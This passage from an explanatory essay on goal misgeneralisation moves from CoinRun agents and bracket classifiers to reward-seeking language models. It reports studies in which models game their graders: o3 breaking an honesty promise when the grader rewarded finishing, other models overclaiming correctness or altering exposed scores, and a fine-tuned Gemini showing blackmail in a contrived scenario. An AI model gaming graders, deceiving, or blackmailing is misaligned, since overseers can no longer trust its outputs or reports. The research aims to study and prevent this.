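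Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation helped further. Based on the 59% figure, an agent that only runs right would miss the coin in about 41% of those levels, or 0.8% of all training levels. That is close to the 1% used in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, though the two tasks are too different for the match to mean much.

Training didn't have to include every coin position used in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a CoinRun agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed at random within a region in one corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. One possible reason for the difference is that a CoinRun agent passes through most of the level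 anyway, so heading for any visible coin works everywhere, while the maze agent can go to the corner and then look around, a shortcut that keeps working while the region is small.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. The proxy, collecting keys, is a step in the intended solution, much as comparing the totals is a step in checking Nested.

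The agents behaved consistently across seeds, whereas Li and colleagues' bracket classifiers often learned different rules when only the seed changed.

### Why a simple proxy might win

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that the problem extends to the alignment of advanced AI. Their argument has three steps:

1. Most alignment methods, including training on human preferences, work by changing the data a model learns from.
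2. The data affect the model's behaviour in new situations only indirectly, by shaping the algorithms that develop inside it.
3. Developers don't understand this process well enough to predict which algorithm they will get.

They add that a misaligned solution can win even when the data single out the aligned one, by the same free-energy trade-off that could let Equal-Count survive a few disambiguating examples. The simpler solution remains more probable as long as

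n / log n < (gap in local learning coefficient) / (gap in loss)

For example, suppose the aligned solution has a coefficient 1,000 higher and an average loss 0.01 lower. The simpler proxy solution is more probable until the training set has about 1.4 million examples. If the data make the difference in loss ten times as large, the threshold falls to about 117,000. These numbers are only illustrative.

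Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect aligned behaviour to be the more complex solution because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. That is plausible, but the bracket results are a reason for caution, since two-layer transformers leaned towards Nested even though its program is longer. The researchers also cite an experiment in which transformers trained on a regression task first approached a general solution, then moved to a more complex one based on memorisation, which had a higher coefficient.

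*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to agents. It replaces loss with *regret*, the difference between the maximum possible reward and the reward a policy earns, and proves that the local learning coefficient of the regret function governs which policies a Bayesian learner prefers. The learner may prefer a simpler policy that earns less reward, depending on how many trajectories (records of an agent's actions and their results) it has seen. In a grid game, trained agents improved in sudden steps, and at each step the regret fell as the estimated coefficient rose.

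In CoinRun with the coin always at the end, running right and seeking the coin have about the same regret, so the theory predicts that which one the agent learns depends on their coefficients. Placing a few coins randomly raises the regret of running right, which should eventually outweigh any advantage it has in simplicity. Nobody has measured the two coefficients, so this remains a possible explanation of the 2% result. In reinforcement learning, unlike in the bracket task, the agent's actions also partly determine what data it sees, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list among the problems that a theory of alignment still has to solve.

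### A proxy that agrees with every grade

Equal-Count mislabels strings such as `())(`, but some proxies always match the label. For example, a language model might learn to do whatever its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs in training, will reward. If the model predicts the grader well, it earns full reward on any new example the developer adds. When the grader scores an example wrongly, this proxy and the intended goal lead to different outputs, but training then favours the proxy.

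Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call such a model a *reward-seeker*. They argue that widening the training distribution, the usual remedy for a proxy, may therefore fail. Their test changes what the model believes about the grader, instead of searching for an input on which the two goals differ:

1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one option and the users or developers prefer the opposite.
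2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how much their behaviour differs.

The documents have to mention two parties. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain coding style, it might adopt that style because it inferred that users like it too. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

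They then tested saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after the documents taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% after they taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On 14 coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, while preferences between the other parties changed little.

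This is good evidence that what o3 had learned about its grader affected its behaviour, and that the effect grew during this run, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blogger called vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The results might differ because of the amount or type of training, but neither experiment tested this.

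### Does variety favour the intended goal?

Placing coins randomly helped because it made always running to the right fail. More varied training tasks don't make reward-seeking fail in the same way, and they may even encourage it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

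Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over ten environments. A habit that helps in only one environment is reinforced by at most 100 updates, while one that helps everywhere can be reinforced by all 1,000. With 100 environments, the local habit is reinforced by at most ten. In the toy model of this process described in the post *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could dominate even when it was initially rare, provided the training was diverse enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more diversity it needed.

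The calculation assumes that reinforcing reward-seeking in one environment makes it more likely in the others. If every environment requires a different way of working out what the grader rewards, reward-seeking loses much of its advantage. A reader of *Physics of RL* also pointed out that arithmetic works across environments without being reward-seeking. Carefully following a user's instructions does too, so training on a variety of environments could also strengthen an intended disposition.

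Variety in training therefore favours general strategies over local ones, which helps the designer only if the proxy is local. "Run right" is local because it fails when the coin is moved. If following instructions and seeking reward both earn full reward in every environment, variety favours neither. Any environment with a faulty grader gives reward-seeking an advantage.

OpenAI reported a more encouraging result after mixing a small amount of data rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a broader training run. The model improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating to get a higher score. These gains extended to domains and grading set-ups absent from training, and the model became harder to steer towards harm. This shows that good behaviour can generalise widely from limited data. But a model that had learned what graders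 usually reward could also do well on many of these evaluations. Applying the contrastive documents to models trained with and without the added data would help distinguish these explanations.

### Unlisted rivals and missing labels

The bracket researchers could write down both rules, but nobody has a list of the goals that a large model might learn instead of the intended one. Even for CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had to consider whether the agent was moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and they needed further experiments to support the first explanation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides "seeking reward" into several goals. A model might care about the reward for a whole episode, or only about the rewards that follow a single action. The analysis predicts that real models will have mixtures of goals without clear boundaries.

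This limits the practical lesson from brackets, though the contrast is smaller than it seems, because the bracket researchers hadn't listed First-Symbol beforehand either. They found it by comparing networks' outputs. But comparing two CoinRun agents that both run past the coin would not reveal the problem, so it would help to compare models that differ in architecture or training data as well as in seed.

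A test case that separates two possible goals can't show whether an agent learned the wrong one unless we know which goal the designer intended. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training task was consistent with either.

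Automatic graders can also be wrong. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models that learned to exploit loopholes in four test environments, for example by overclaiming that their answers were correct or by changing an exposed score. In some cases, the normal performance score stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common. Similarly, in a bracket task, a grader that marked `())(` as correct would make Equal-Count the better fit.

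Removing suspect examples may not help much either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini fine-tuned on example responses. They found small sets of prompts that mattered a lot for two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Dropping these prompts did not remove the traits, but keeping them and using responses from a different model did.

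This is what one would expect from the bracket task, because deleting examples leaves the remaining data just as ambiguous, while a different answer to the same prompt can contradict the unwanted behaviour. However, the traits probably came from many examples at once, and Engels and Nanda could not identify exactly which features of the data produced them.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for most progress in machine learning. They reply that engineers built the first steam engines by trial and error too, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures. The coin experiments partly support the objection, since researchers could think of moving the coin without a theory of generalisation. But this fix depended on knowing the proxy and having an easy, reliable way to score the new levels.

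### Models that start from pretraining

The bracket networks started from random weights, but a large language model learns from a huge amount of text before reward training begins, so it may already represent the intended goal, the proxy or both. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, models pretrained on more English text needed fewer examples to overcome a surface rule. Pretraining could therefore make alignment easier than the bracket results suggest.

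It can also settle the choice in the wrong direction. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that when two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, reinforcement learning can amplify whichever the starting model already uses more. A simple calculation illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a model uses method A 60% of the time and method B 20% of the time, and fails the other 20%. Both methods earn 1 point and failure earns 0, so the average is 0.8. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the score that determines how often a method is used changes in proportion to

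(how often the model uses the method) × (its reward − the average reward)

This gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B. A's lead grows even though B is just as good. Once failures become rare, both changes approach zero, and training does not move the model back towards B.

Reinforcement learning also can't reward behaviour that never occurs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track how traits change in training. In its toy model, a trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it was positively correlated with something that did, and less common when the correlation was negative, but a trait's frequency can't change if no output shows it.

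In supervised training, the label "reject" on `())(` affects the weights even if the network is almost certain to accept the string. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn the intended goal from a situation that separates it from a proxy only if the model sometimes acts on the intended goal there. A designer may have to supply demonstrations first, or start from a model that already behaves as intended some of the time.

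Pretraining changes how likely a model is to learn each solution, but the training data remain ambiguous. It may also make small changes to the data more influential. Wang and Murfet changed the share of bracket networks that learned each rule without adding any strings that distinguish the rules. It is an open question whether a similar method could make a pretrained model less of a reward-seeker.

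### Goals and classification rules

A bracket classifier gives a single answer, whereas an agent with a goal takes a series of actions and can adjust them when something gets in its way. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour in a new environment. The first supposes that the agent is trying to maximise some reward function, and averages the resulting action probabilities over many possible functions. The second supposes that the agent is following a fixed policy with no goal. They count behaviour as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation fits its behaviour better on average.

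The researchers could calculate these probabilities only in a small grid world, and the result depends on which reward functions and policies one considers plausible beforehand. For CoinRun, they inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour. Even there, a single goal is too simple a description, because the part of the agent that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to value a location.

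Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can depend on the situation. A model might reason about graders on coding tasks but show no sign of it when answering ordinary questions. The bracket networks with middling Nested scores resemble this more closely than those that followed one rule exactly.

The bracket task also makes it hard to separate a wrong goal from a lack of ability. A network that accepts `())(` may have learned Equal-Count, or it may have learned a depth check that is too weak to detect a single violation. In CoinRun, the agent could clearly avoid obstacles and cross the level, so running past the coin was not simply incompetence. The distinction matters for safety because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm than an incompetent one could. A bracket classifier's mistakes are all wrong labels, so its error rate does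 not measure that danger.
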